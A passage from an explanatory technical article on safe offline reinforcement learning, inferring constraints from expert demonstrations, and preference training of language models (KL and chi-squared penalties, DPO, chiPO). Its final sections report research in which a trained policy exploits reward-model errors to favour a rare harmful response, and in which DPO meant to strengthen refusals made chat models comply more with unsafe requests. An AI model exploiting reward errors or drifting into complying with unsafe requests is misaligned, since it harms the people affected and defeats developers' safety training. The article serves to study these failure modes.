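The minimum reflects that the robot can choose the safest next action. The maximum carries a later violation back to earlier states. With γ at 0.9 and a value of 1 at the collision, a state one step before an unavoidable collision has a value of −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.80. The value is 0.62 two steps before and 0.46 three steps before. Seven steps before, the value is below zero, and the learner would wrongly treat the state as feasible. With γ at 0.99, the value stays positive up to 68 steps before the collision.

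If the log contains no violations, every h is −1, so the recursion gives −1 everywhere. A robot about to hit the shelf gets the same value as one parked at its charger. Researchers still design such methods for data with known violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for example, assumes a dataset with both safe and unsafe trips.

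### Adding a rule and simulated accidents

Xue and colleagues tested one such method, FISOR, on data with no violations. FISOR estimates feasibility values, then optimizes for reward in feasible states and for fewer violations in the others. With no violations in the data, it treats every state as feasible and optimizes for reward everywhere. The researchers deleted the unsafe samples from data for 12 navigation tasks and 5 tasks with speed limits, and set a total cost limit of 10 per episode. FISOR exceeded that cost limit on all 17 tasks, with an average cost of about 107.

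Their remedy, PROCO, supplies the missing information from outside the log. It starts with a safety rule in ordinary language and a description of what the robot's sensors measure. A language model turns these into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, and is instructed to count near misses as unsafe. PROCO then checks the program against data. The program should flag all 100 unsafe samples that the researchers kept for each task, and between 10% and 30% of the safe samples. If it doesn't, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to ten times.

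In one pushing task, the rule was to stay at least 30 centimetres from hazards and not to touch pillars. The first program, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, used exactly 30 centimetres for hazards and flagged 2% of the safe samples. The second used 60 centimetres and flagged 40%. The third used 45 centimetres.

PROCO also trains several networks on the safe data to predict the robot's next state. It uses them to simulate single steps from recorded states, with random noise added to the action, and keeps the steps that the program labels as unsafe. If the networks disagree about the next state, PROCO uses the most dangerous prediction. The unsafe steps give the feasibility recursion violations to work backwards from. The policy still learns only from recorded actions.

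The table shows the results with FISOR, including versions that leave out one part of PROCO. The cost limit is 1. Rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the original dataset and 1 is the highest.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 17 | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
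| Without simulated steps | 7 | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| Without the instruction to be cautious | 10 | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| Without checking the program against data | 8 | 1.45 | 0.15 |

Even a learner that only copied safe data exceeded the limit on every task. Training a learner to seek reward on the same data more than doubled the average cost, and PROCO reduced it to 0.60.

PROCO learned from the 100 unsafe samples as well as from safe data and a rule. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the first program allowed a 5% margin but still missed 2 of the 100 samples, because the sensors record the speed only at the end of each step. The language model needed two more attempts, and its final margin was 15%. Without the unsafe samples, nobody would have noticed the mistake. The last row of the table doesn't isolate the effect of the unsafe samples, since that version also skips the check on safe samples.

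PROCO has to keep its simulations short. When it simulated five steps in a row instead of one, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41, mostly in the navigation tasks, where the networks predict less accurately. The rule also has to concern something the sensors measure, and the current version can't work from camera images. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the program instead of a language model, so the essential addition to the data is the rule. Some methods try to infer the rule from how experts behave, which requires assumptions about the experts.

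PROCO also gave up much of the reward. In six of the 17 tasks, the reward was 0.03 or less, about the same as the worst recorded trips, so the robot may have hardly attempted the task. The loss was smaller on other tasks. For example, a four-legged robot with a speed limit scored 0.52 with no violations. According to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies from safe offline learning often end up either unsafe or overly conservative. On many tasks, PROCO changed FISOR from unsafe to overly conservative.

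### Why the two papers disagree

The papers disagree partly because they use different limits, 34.29 in one and 10 in the other. They share 12 navigation tasks, and converting their results to total cost per episode allows a rough comparison.

| Method, trained after removing violations | Average cost per episode on the 12 shared tasks |
|---|---|
| ATAC | 36 |
| PSPI | 37 |
| Cloning | 42 |
| FISOR | 118 |
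| FISOR with PROCO | 8 |

By the stricter limit, ATAC and PSPI would also fail all 12 tasks, since the lowest cost either achieved was about 17. But they did much better than FISOR. The comparison is approximate because the two teams prepared their data separately and only one used costs to tune pessimism.

The algorithms explain much of the remaining difference. FISOR learns its values in the style of implicit Q-learning, and *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* doesn't prove its theorem for any of the methods that Xue and colleagues tested. Their results therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they show that an engineer can't assume a method has a survival instinct just because it learns offline and stays fairly close to its data.

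How researchers cut the trips matters more for some algorithms than for others. When they delete a violation, the step before it leads to a state with no recorded next action. Pessimistic value iteration gives that state the lowest possible value, which deters the robot from entering it. FISOR's networks probably estimate its value from similar states, which all look feasible in a log without violations. The robot is then not deterred and continues towards the shelf.

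In theory, a strong enough survival instinct also keeps a robot out of infeasible states, from which every route ends in a violation. If the data contains no violations, every such route also leaves the data. A learner that plans to stay in the data for the whole trip would therefore brake in time, even without a rule against collisions. It would also brake just as early for a harmless curtain if no driver in the data had driven through it.

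This works only under the theorem's condition that some safe policy stays within the support of the data. Suppose every driver approached the shelf at 2 metres per second and a supervisor caught the robot at 60 centimetres each time. The log would contain no violations but also no braking, so the robot would have no recorded way to stay safe. If a few drivers had braked at 1.5 metres, the condition could hold.

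The circle tasks may come close to violating it. The robot earns reward for following a circle that crosses forbidden boundaries, so deleting the violations can leave arcs that end at a boundary, often with the robot still moving fast. Xue and colleagues separately tested a four-legged robot on a circle task. FISOR produced many violations after training on the safe data, while FISOR with PROCO produced none and performed about as well as a version of FISOR trained with many unsafe samples.

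The costs in a log are zero whether or not the condition holds. An engineer can instead check whether, near hazards, the robot slowed down and turned away or the recording stopped.

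## When does an expert's avoidance show that an action is forbidden?

PROCO needs someone to state the safety rule. When nobody can, the drivers' behaviour may still reveal it, because people who know of a danger tend to avoid it. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the drivers would have used the ramp if they had been free to.

Suppose ten recorded choices at the junction never include exit C, the ramp. Let p be the probability that a driver picks C when the rules permit it. If the choices are independent, the chance of ten choices without C is (1 − p)^10 when C is permitted and 1 when there is a ban that everyone obeys. After N choices, the log therefore favours a ban by a ratio of

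$$\frac{1}{(1-p)^N}$$

| How often drivers would take C if permitted | Ratio after 10 choices | Ratio after 104 choices | Choices needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the time | 58 to 1 | over 10^18 to 1 | 8 |
| 5% | 1.7 to 1 | 207 to 1 | 59 |
| 1% | 1.1 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 299 |

An action's absence from the data is evidence that it is forbidden only if the expert had a reason to take it. No driver in the log drove in circles at the junction, but this is no evidence of a rule against it, because the drivers had no reason to do so.

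The ratio also has to be combined with the prior probability of a ban. After ten choices and a ratio of 58 to 1, someone who had expected one exit in a hundred to be forbidden would put the probability of a ban at only 37%.

### Learning from permitted examples alone

Linguists faced this problem long before roboticists did. Children hear the sentences people use, but adults seldom tell them which sentences are wrong. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied when a learner can find a rule from positive examples alone, meaning examples of what the rule permits. Gold's learner sees permitted items one at a time, in any order, and revises its guess after each. Every permitted item eventually appears. The learner succeeds if it reaches the right rule and never changes its guess again. Gold treated each rule as the set of items it permits, and proved that no learner can succeed on every rule in a collection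 that includes all finite sets and at least one infinite set.

A limit on how many boxes a robot may carry shows why. Suppose the rule is either "at most n boxes" or "no limit". A teacher shows loads of one box until the learner guesses "at most 1", then loads of two until it guesses "at most 2", and so on. If the learner at some point never makes the next guess, it fails to learn that next limit, even though it has seen every load the limit permits. If it always makes the next guess, it eventually sees every possible load, but its guess keeps changing and never settles on "no limit".

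In 1980, Dana Angluin found the condition under which a learner can identify a rule from permitted examples alone. Each candidate rule needs a finite set of telltale examples that no stricter candidate permits in full, and a technical requirement about computability must also hold. Suppose the candidates are "no limit" and every possible limit on the number of boxes in a load. A single load of five boxes is a telltale set for "at most 5". "No limit" has no such set, because any finite collection of loads also fits some limit. If we remove "no limit" from the candidates, the learner can guess that the limit is the largest load seen so far. A learner of prohibitions therefore has to start with a restricted list of candidate rules.

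The Bayesian reply to Gold assumes that examples come at random from whatever the rule permits, not from a teacher who can choose a misleading order. A rule that permits k equally likely items gives n examples a probability of (1/k)^n, so as n grows, stricter rules that fit the examples become more likely relative to looser ones. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called this the *size principle*. Ten trips through A and B are (1/2)^10 ÷ (1/3)^10 = 58 times as likely if the rules permit two exits as if they permit three, which is the first ratio in the table. Linguists call the absence of expected examples *indirect negative evidence*. A child who hears "went" hundreds of times but never hears "goed" has a reason to stop saying "goed", even if nobody corrects the child.

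Whether avoidance shows that an action is forbidden depends on how the examples were produced. Suppose a scheduler assigned every trip to exit A or exit B to spread the traffic, and a supervisor later confirmed that both were permitted. The log and the supervisor's answer would be the same whether or not exit C was banned, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and they give no evidence of a ban.

### The ban that best explains the behaviour

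Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the likelihood ratio into an algorithm. They assume that the learner knows the reward R and that an expert is more likely to choose a trip ξ the more it pays:

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible trips, and β sets how closely the expert follows the reward. At β = 0, the expert chooses at random. A ban removes some trips from the sum and makes all the others more likely by the same factor. If the model gives trips that break the ban a total probability of p, and no demonstration breaks it, then adding the ban makes N demonstrations 1/(1 − p)^N times as likely. The best ban removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated trip.

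In this model, the ramp's reward affects how often drivers would take it if it were allowed. Suppose exits A and B have rewards of 0.60 and 0.80, and β is 10. If the ramp is a shortcut with a reward of 1.00, drivers would take it on 87% of trips, so ten trips without it are more than 500 million times as likely if it is banned as if it is allowed. If the ramp is a slow detour with a reward of 0.40, drivers would take it on 1.6% of trips, and ten trips without it are 1.2 times as likely under a ban.

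If the learner may combine bans freely, the best explanation is always to ban everything the demonstrations don't contain, which is a support constraint. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one simple ban at a time, on a single place, action or feature. They measure fit by the KL divergence between the demonstrated trips and the predicted ones. Each new ban lowers the divergence by −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, before the ban is added, of a trip that violates it. They stop when the next ban would improve the fit by less than a threshold.

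With the preferred threshold of 0.1, the method therefore bans an action only if the model predicts it on more than about 9.5% of trips, however many demonstrations there are. It would never ban a forbidden exit that drivers would otherwise take on 5% of trips, even after a million trips without it. But it could ban an exit predicted on 10% of trips after three trips without it, although those three trips are only about 1.4 times as likely if the exit is forbidden as if it is allowed.

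In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found several of the true bans but missed one on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, many of the inferred bans were false.

Scobee and Sastry also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three free squares as blocked. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so the researchers had evidence of how people would walk if nothing stopped them, which a warehouse log seldom provides.

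### Learning bans with a neural network

Adding bans one by one becomes impractical for a robot with a hundred sensor readings. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a network ζ(s,a) that gives a number near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. In the paper's example, the lower of two bridges is the quickest way to the goal in a simulator, but in the real world there is a lion on it, so an expert who knows about the lion takes the upper one. The learner sees that the expert gave up reward and concludes that the lower bridge is forbidden, without finding out why.

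Training alternates between two steps. A policy first learns in the simulator to earn as much reward as it can under the current bans. The network's weights θ then move in the direction

$$g_{\text{expert}}-g_{\text{policy}}$$

where g_expert is the direction that most quickly raises the average of log ζ over the expert's trips, and g_policy is the same for trips by the policy from the first step. For a whole trip, ζ is the product of the network's outputs at each step. The first term raises ζ where the expert went, and the second lowers it where the policy goes. If both go to the same places, the terms cancel. An additional charge for every ban keeps the number of bans small. All this requires a simulator in which the policy can try forbidden actions, so the method isn't offline in the strict sense.

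Anwar and colleagues tested whether learned bans still work on a different robot. They gave a four-legged robot no rule against going more than 3 units backwards, and instead learned the rule from demonstrations. One comparison method, adapted from imitation learning, did as well as their own on this robot. They then gave the learned bans to a robot called Point, which had a different task, and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Only the bans from their own method let the new robots reach expert-level rewards. With the comparison method's bans, the new robots broke no rules but earned less than robots given no rules. The comparison method had apparently forbidden much of what the expert simply hadn't done, a mistake that didn't show on the original robot.

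Later, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on five robot tasks and two highway driving tasks and found that none was consistently best. With Anwar and colleagues' method, one robot broke the hidden rule in 0% of test runs and another in 88%. In the highway tasks, the car exceeded a speed limit in 31% of runs and came closer than a minimum distance in 41%.

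The benchmark also included demonstrations in which experts break the rule. The learned policies broke it more often as the share of these demonstrations rose from 20% to 50% to 80%. The method of Anwar and colleagues held up best, but it too did much worse at 80%. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rejects any ban that a demonstration breaks, so a single violation is enough to make it reject the correct rule.

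### Presumed violations near the expert's path

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that combines two sources of evidence to infer the rule without a simulator or any recorded violation.

One comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best permitted choice. Let c be a function that is positive when an action breaks the rule. Leaving out the terms for the robot's dynamics, the conditions are

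$$\nabla r=\lambda\nabla c,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad c\le 0,\qquad \lambda c=0$$

Suppose the reward for driving at speed v is v − v²/4, which is highest at 2 metres per second. An expert who drives at 1 metre per second could earn more by going faster, since the slope of the reward there is 0.5. A speed limit must be preventing this, so λ is 0.5, c is 0, and the limit is exactly 1 metre per second. If the expert drives at 2 metres per second, the slope and λ are both zero, and the learner can conclude only that any limit is at least 2 metres per second.

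The other source is simulated behaviour that would have earned more reward than the expert's. CF-KKT trains a network on the expert's data to predict the next state. It then takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, creates 64 versions by adding random noise to the controls, and predicts where each would lead. Each version's score is its predicted reward plus an estimate of the value of its final state. If a version scores higher than the expert's own controls, CF-KKT presumes that it breaks the rule and trains c to be positive, on average, along that path.

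This presumption is correct if the expert is optimal and the predictions and values are exact. If a higher-reward path broke no rule, the expert could have followed it and then continued in the best permitted way, so the expert would not have been optimal. An ordinary learner that estimates 0.90 for the ramp and 0.80 for exit B drives up the ramp, whereas CF-KKT would treat the same estimates as evidence that the ramp is forbidden. With CF-KKT, an extrapolation error therefore leads to a needless ban instead of a fall.

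The first tests of CF-KKT used four simulated mazes with hidden forbidden areas. The overlap between the learned and true areas, measured as their intersection divided by their union, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that also learns from data that may include rule-breaking. Every method marked as forbidden the 15% of positions it rated most suspicious, so this score measures how well a method ranks positions, but not whether it can locate the forbidden area's boundary. A planner using CF-KKT's maps spent 4 to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21% for ICSDICE.

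The harder tests used five tasks with simulated walking and running robots. The table gives the average number of rule-breaking steps per 1,000-step episode. In the last column, CF-KKT had to use a network's estimate of the reward instead of the true formula.

| Robot | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
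| Ant | Combined speed of four joints at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper | Foot angle at most 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah | No further back than −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

CF-KKT learned each rule from 50,000 steps of rule-abiding expert data. But the researchers then trained the robots' policies with an additional 200,000 steps of mixed data, after removing the steps that the learned rule forbade. In the walker's mixed data, 74% of the steps violated the true rule. The results therefore show that safe demonstrations can be enough to learn a useful rule, but they don't show how well a policy would do if it was also trained only on safe data.

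The learned rules were also less accurate than the violation counts suggest. On all five tasks, they permitted less of the mixed data than the true rule did. For the hopper, the true rule permitted 45% and the learned rule 24%. Given one permitted and one forbidden state, CF-KKT rated the forbidden one as more suspicious 99% of the time for the half-cheetah, but only about 60% of the time for the hopper and for the ant with the joint-speed rule. Guessing would give 50%.

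In those two tasks, the reward doesn't directly depend on the forbidden quantity. By contrast, a robot with a speed limit gets more reward the faster it goes, and the half-cheetah gets as much reward for running backwards as forwards. Five tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with the likelihood ratio, since a rule is easiest to detect when breaking it is rewarded.

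Neither source of evidence was enough alone. With only the simulated paths, the learned rule forbade every step in the mixed data on all five tasks. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five.

### Testing the assumptions

All these calculations require knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned one, violations rose on all five tasks and exceeded those of ICSDICE on two. The KKT conditions depend on the reward's slopes, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the reward well. Violations fell when the researchers also trained the network to match the true reward's slopes, but that requires knowing the true reward.

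Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that needs no reward. It uses demonstrations from experts with different goals and permits only mixtures of their behaviour. It treats everything else as unsafe, so it avoids unfamiliar behaviour without learning what is actually forbidden.

The expert also has to be close to optimal. Zhang and colleagues gave their method the form of the rule but left one number unknown. From a single demonstration, the method estimated the half-cheetah's limit as −2.98, when the true value was −3. For an ant with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, and the ant's demonstrations fitted the KKT conditions for optimality less well.

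An engineer can partly check this assumption by comparing options known to be permitted. In the warehouse log, the drivers took exit A 25 times as often as exit B, although B had the higher average reward. In Scobee and Sastry's model, the exit with the lower reward is never the more likely choice for any β of zero or more. The drivers were evidently following habit or some other goal, so their avoidance of the ramp is weak evidence that it is forbidden.

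Errors in the learned *dynamics* can create false violations. Zhang and colleagues checked the simulated paths that CF-KKT kept in the robot tasks and found that 92 to 100% did break the rule at some point. This is weaker evidence where violations are common anyway. For the walker, 97% of the steps on those paths broke the rule, but that is only 1.3 times the rate in the mixed data. The paths can also stray far from the demonstrations. The robots' controls range from −1 to 1, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 2, so a control that the expert left at 0 ends up at one of its limits about 62% of the time. The dynamics network must then predict the results of actions that the expert may never have taken.

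Even with a perfect model, avoidance can have causes other than a ban. Suppose there is a probability q that none of the drivers knew the ramp existed. The ratio in favour of a ban is then

$$\frac{1}{q+(1-q)(1-p)^N}\;\le\;\frac1q$$

If q is 20%, the ratio can't exceed 5 to 1, however many trips the data includes. The 58 to 1 from the first table falls to 4.7 to 1. The same limit applies to a habit that all the drivers share. Experts who learned the job separately provide better evidence. If ten such drivers each make one choice, and each has an independent 20% chance of not knowing about the ramp, the ratio is 22 to 1.

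The benchmarks don't test cases where experts avoid an action out of ignorance or habit. Liu, Luo and colleagues built the highway tasks from recordings of real traffic, but their experts were programs trained to obey the hidden rule. They couldn't use the human drivers because nobody knows exactly which rules those drivers were following.

An expert may also avoid an action that is permitted but costly. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues gives an example in which an expert always takes a route worth 9 over a shorter one worth 10. The shorter route may be forbidden, or it may have a hidden cost slightly above 1, say 1.5, which would lower its value to 8.5. Both explanations fit the demonstrations equally well. Now suppose the longer route's value drops to 8. The learner should still take it if the shorter route is forbidden, but should switch if the shorter route only has a hidden cost.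 Demonstrations in which the permitted alternative is very poor could separate the two explanations, because an expert would eventually accept a mere cost.

Finally, an action may be missing because it was *impossible*. Scobee and Sastry deliberately include this case. Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method would treat both as constraints. The difference doesn't matter for predicting that car's behaviour, but a learner that transfers the constraints to a more powerful car should keep only the speed limit.

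The likelihood ratio also applies to demonstrations, the good answers that people write to train a language model. Suppose a certain harmful kind of reply would make up one answer in 10,000 if it were acceptable. Its absence from 10,000 demonstrations, about as many as InstructGPT used, then favours a ban by only 2.7 to 1. Prompts that ask for the harmful reply are much more informative. If writers would grant such a request nine times out of ten when it was acceptable, three refusals in a row favour a ban by 1,000 to 1. However, fine-tuning on demonstrations only makes the recorded refusals more likely and doesn't calculate this ratio, so whether the model also refuses other harmful requests depends on how it generalises.

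## Does preference training keep a language model near its data?

Preference training has the same parts as offline reinforcement learning. The reference model corresponds to the behaviour policy, and in the standard theoretical set-up it generates the pairs of responses that people or AI systems compare. The reward model corresponds to the value estimate. The KL penalty acts as a soft support constraint, since it discourages unusual responses but doesn't forbid any.

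To fit the reward model r, developers usually assume that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the *Bradley–Terry model*, a response that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher wins 95%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that such data can identify only differences in reward, so adding 100 points to the score of every response to a prompt would fit the same choices equally well. If both responses are dangerous, the person still picks one, and training raises its score above the other's, but the comparison doesn't record that both were unacceptable.

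### How little the KL penalty charges

Preference training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses. The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero, as under a strict support constraint. But a language model gives every response some probability, so in practice this excludes no responses.

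Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by one point while scoring all other responses equally. The trained model then gives that response 2.2% of the time with β at 0.1, and 99.8% of the time with β at 0.05.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Moving all probability to the rare response costs β × log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. At a β of 0.05 that is 0.69 points, less than the one point the model seems to gain. They propose a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*:

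$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

| Reference probability of a response | KL charge for always giving it | Chi-squared charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7β | 0.5β |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6β | 49.5β |
| 1 in a million | 13.8β | about 500,000β |

In their training objective they drop the factor of ½, which doubles the last column, but halving β cancels this.

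The chi-squared charge grows so fast because the possible error in the reward model does too. Suppose the reward model's typical error (the root of its average squared error) is only 0.01 on responses from the reference model. It could still overrate a one-in-a-million response by 10 points, because a squared error of 100 on that response adds only 0.0001 to the average. Huang and colleagues show that if the typical error in score differences is ε under the reference model, the average error under another policy is at most about

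$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

which is again 10 in the example. The quantity under the root is an averaged form of the concentrability coefficient, so a charge on it is a charge for poor coverage.

### Preference training without a reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

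$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]$$

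Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. DPO is fully offline because training needs only a fixed set of comparisons.

Huang and colleagues' *chi-squared preference optimisation* (χPO) changes one line of this loss, replacing DPO's log z, where z = π/π_ref, with z + log z. The added z brings in the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the step that turns policies into rewards then fails. With β at 0.05, χPO raises the probability of the overrated response from one in a million to only about 18 in a million.

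They illustrate the difference with a prompt that has four possible responses, which we can think of as a plain answer, a useless one, a rare excellent one, and a rare harmful one. The table applies their example to a file of 100 comparisons, with β = 0.1.

| Response | Reference model | True reward | Fitted reward | After KL training | After χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 93% |
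| Useless | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 4% |
| Rare, excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare, harmful | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% | 3% |

The learner is told in advance that one of the two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. About 13% of the time, neither appears among the 200 responses in the file. The comparisons then fit both possibilities equally well, so the fitted reward may be the wrong one. If it is, the model trained with the KL penalty mostly gives the harmful answer, and its true reward averages 0.20. With χPO the average is 0.47, close to the 0.50 for always giving the plain answer. A larger β helps the KL version, but even at the best setting it gives the plain answer only about 83% of the time.

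### What the stronger penalty guarantees

The general result for χPO resembles the one for pessimistic value iteration. Let J be a policy's average true reward and n the number of comparisons. With a well-chosen β and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a given comparison policy π*. C is that policy's coverage coefficient, R the largest possible reward, V a cap on the reward differences that the policies imply, and |Π| the number of policies that training could choose from. The sign ≲ hides a constant factor. Again only the coverage of the comparison policy matters, whereas the corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that training might choose.

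A developer would find it hard to turn this bound into a number. If rewards run from 0 to 5, the factor e^{2R} is about 22,000. The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and a β chosen without knowing C gives a bound that grows with C instead of √C. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that, without that assumption, no offline method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data covers one good policy.

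A simpler remedy would be to give DPO's loss an imitation term that rewards the model for keeping the reference model's responses likely. Other researchers had proved that this works when the set of candidate reward functions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. Neural networks don't have this property. In an extended version of the four-response example, the reference model gives the two rare responses equally often. Policies that favour one or the other therefore imitate it equally well, so the imitation term cannot break the tie, however much weight it has. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with this term can then lose an amount that shrinks no faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves this bound, while the bound for χPO falls by a factor of about 32.

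They also tested χPO on summarising texts, using a one-billion-parameter language model and about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO wins | χPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

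In the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker. But the researchers modified χPO for these runs and searched over two extra settings that DPO doesn't have. In five of the six rows, the chosen version used a penalty stronger than KL but weaker than chi-squared, because the full chi-squared penalty is harder to optimise. The experiment therefore supports using a stronger penalty than KL, but it doesn't cleanly test the method in the theorem. It also measured summary quality, not harm.

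### Probability that goes to a third response

In the four-response example, the comparisons included only the plain answer and the useless one, and KL training made both less likely. The plain answer fell from 50% to 40% and the useless one from 49% to 0.3%. Developers have also seen in practice that DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment* and explain it differently.

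DPO's loss depends only on how likely the model makes the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Suppose the preferred response starts at 40% and the rejected one at 30%, and training takes them to 10% and 1%. The loss falls because the preferred response goes from 1.3 times as likely as the rejected one to 10 times as likely. But the total probability of all other responses rises from 30% to 89%, and the loss doesn't depend on which responses those are.

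Razin and colleagues first reduced the problem to one prompt and one-word answers. They trained small language models to agree or disagree with a statement, then used DPO to make them prefer one word over another. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

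This happens because of how a language model scores words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and has another vector for each word it could write next. A word's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden vector. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, and the subtraction cancels whatever the two have in common.

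Suppose each word vector has two entries, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (2, 3) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −2), because their negation entries are equal and cancel. A small step s in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 2s and the score of "Never" by 6s, and leaves the score of "Yes" unchanged. "No" therefore rises relative to "Never" but falls relative to "Yes".

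For longer responses, the theory leads to a similarity score, which Razin and colleagues call CHES:

$$\langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\|h^+\|^2$$

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the hidden vectors along the preferred and the rejected response. A high score means that the model's hidden representations of the two responses are similar. The researchers sorted two standard preference datasets by this score and trained on groups of 512 comparisons. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

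They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request. When one response refused and the other complied, the researchers marked the refusal as better. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. Although the training aimed only to make the models refuse, both refused less often afterwards. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The results on held-out requests were similar.

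For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another can make it more likely to comply, even though neither response shows compliance. Training it to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely in the same way. When the researchers trained separately on pairs in which both responses complied, compliance also became more likely.

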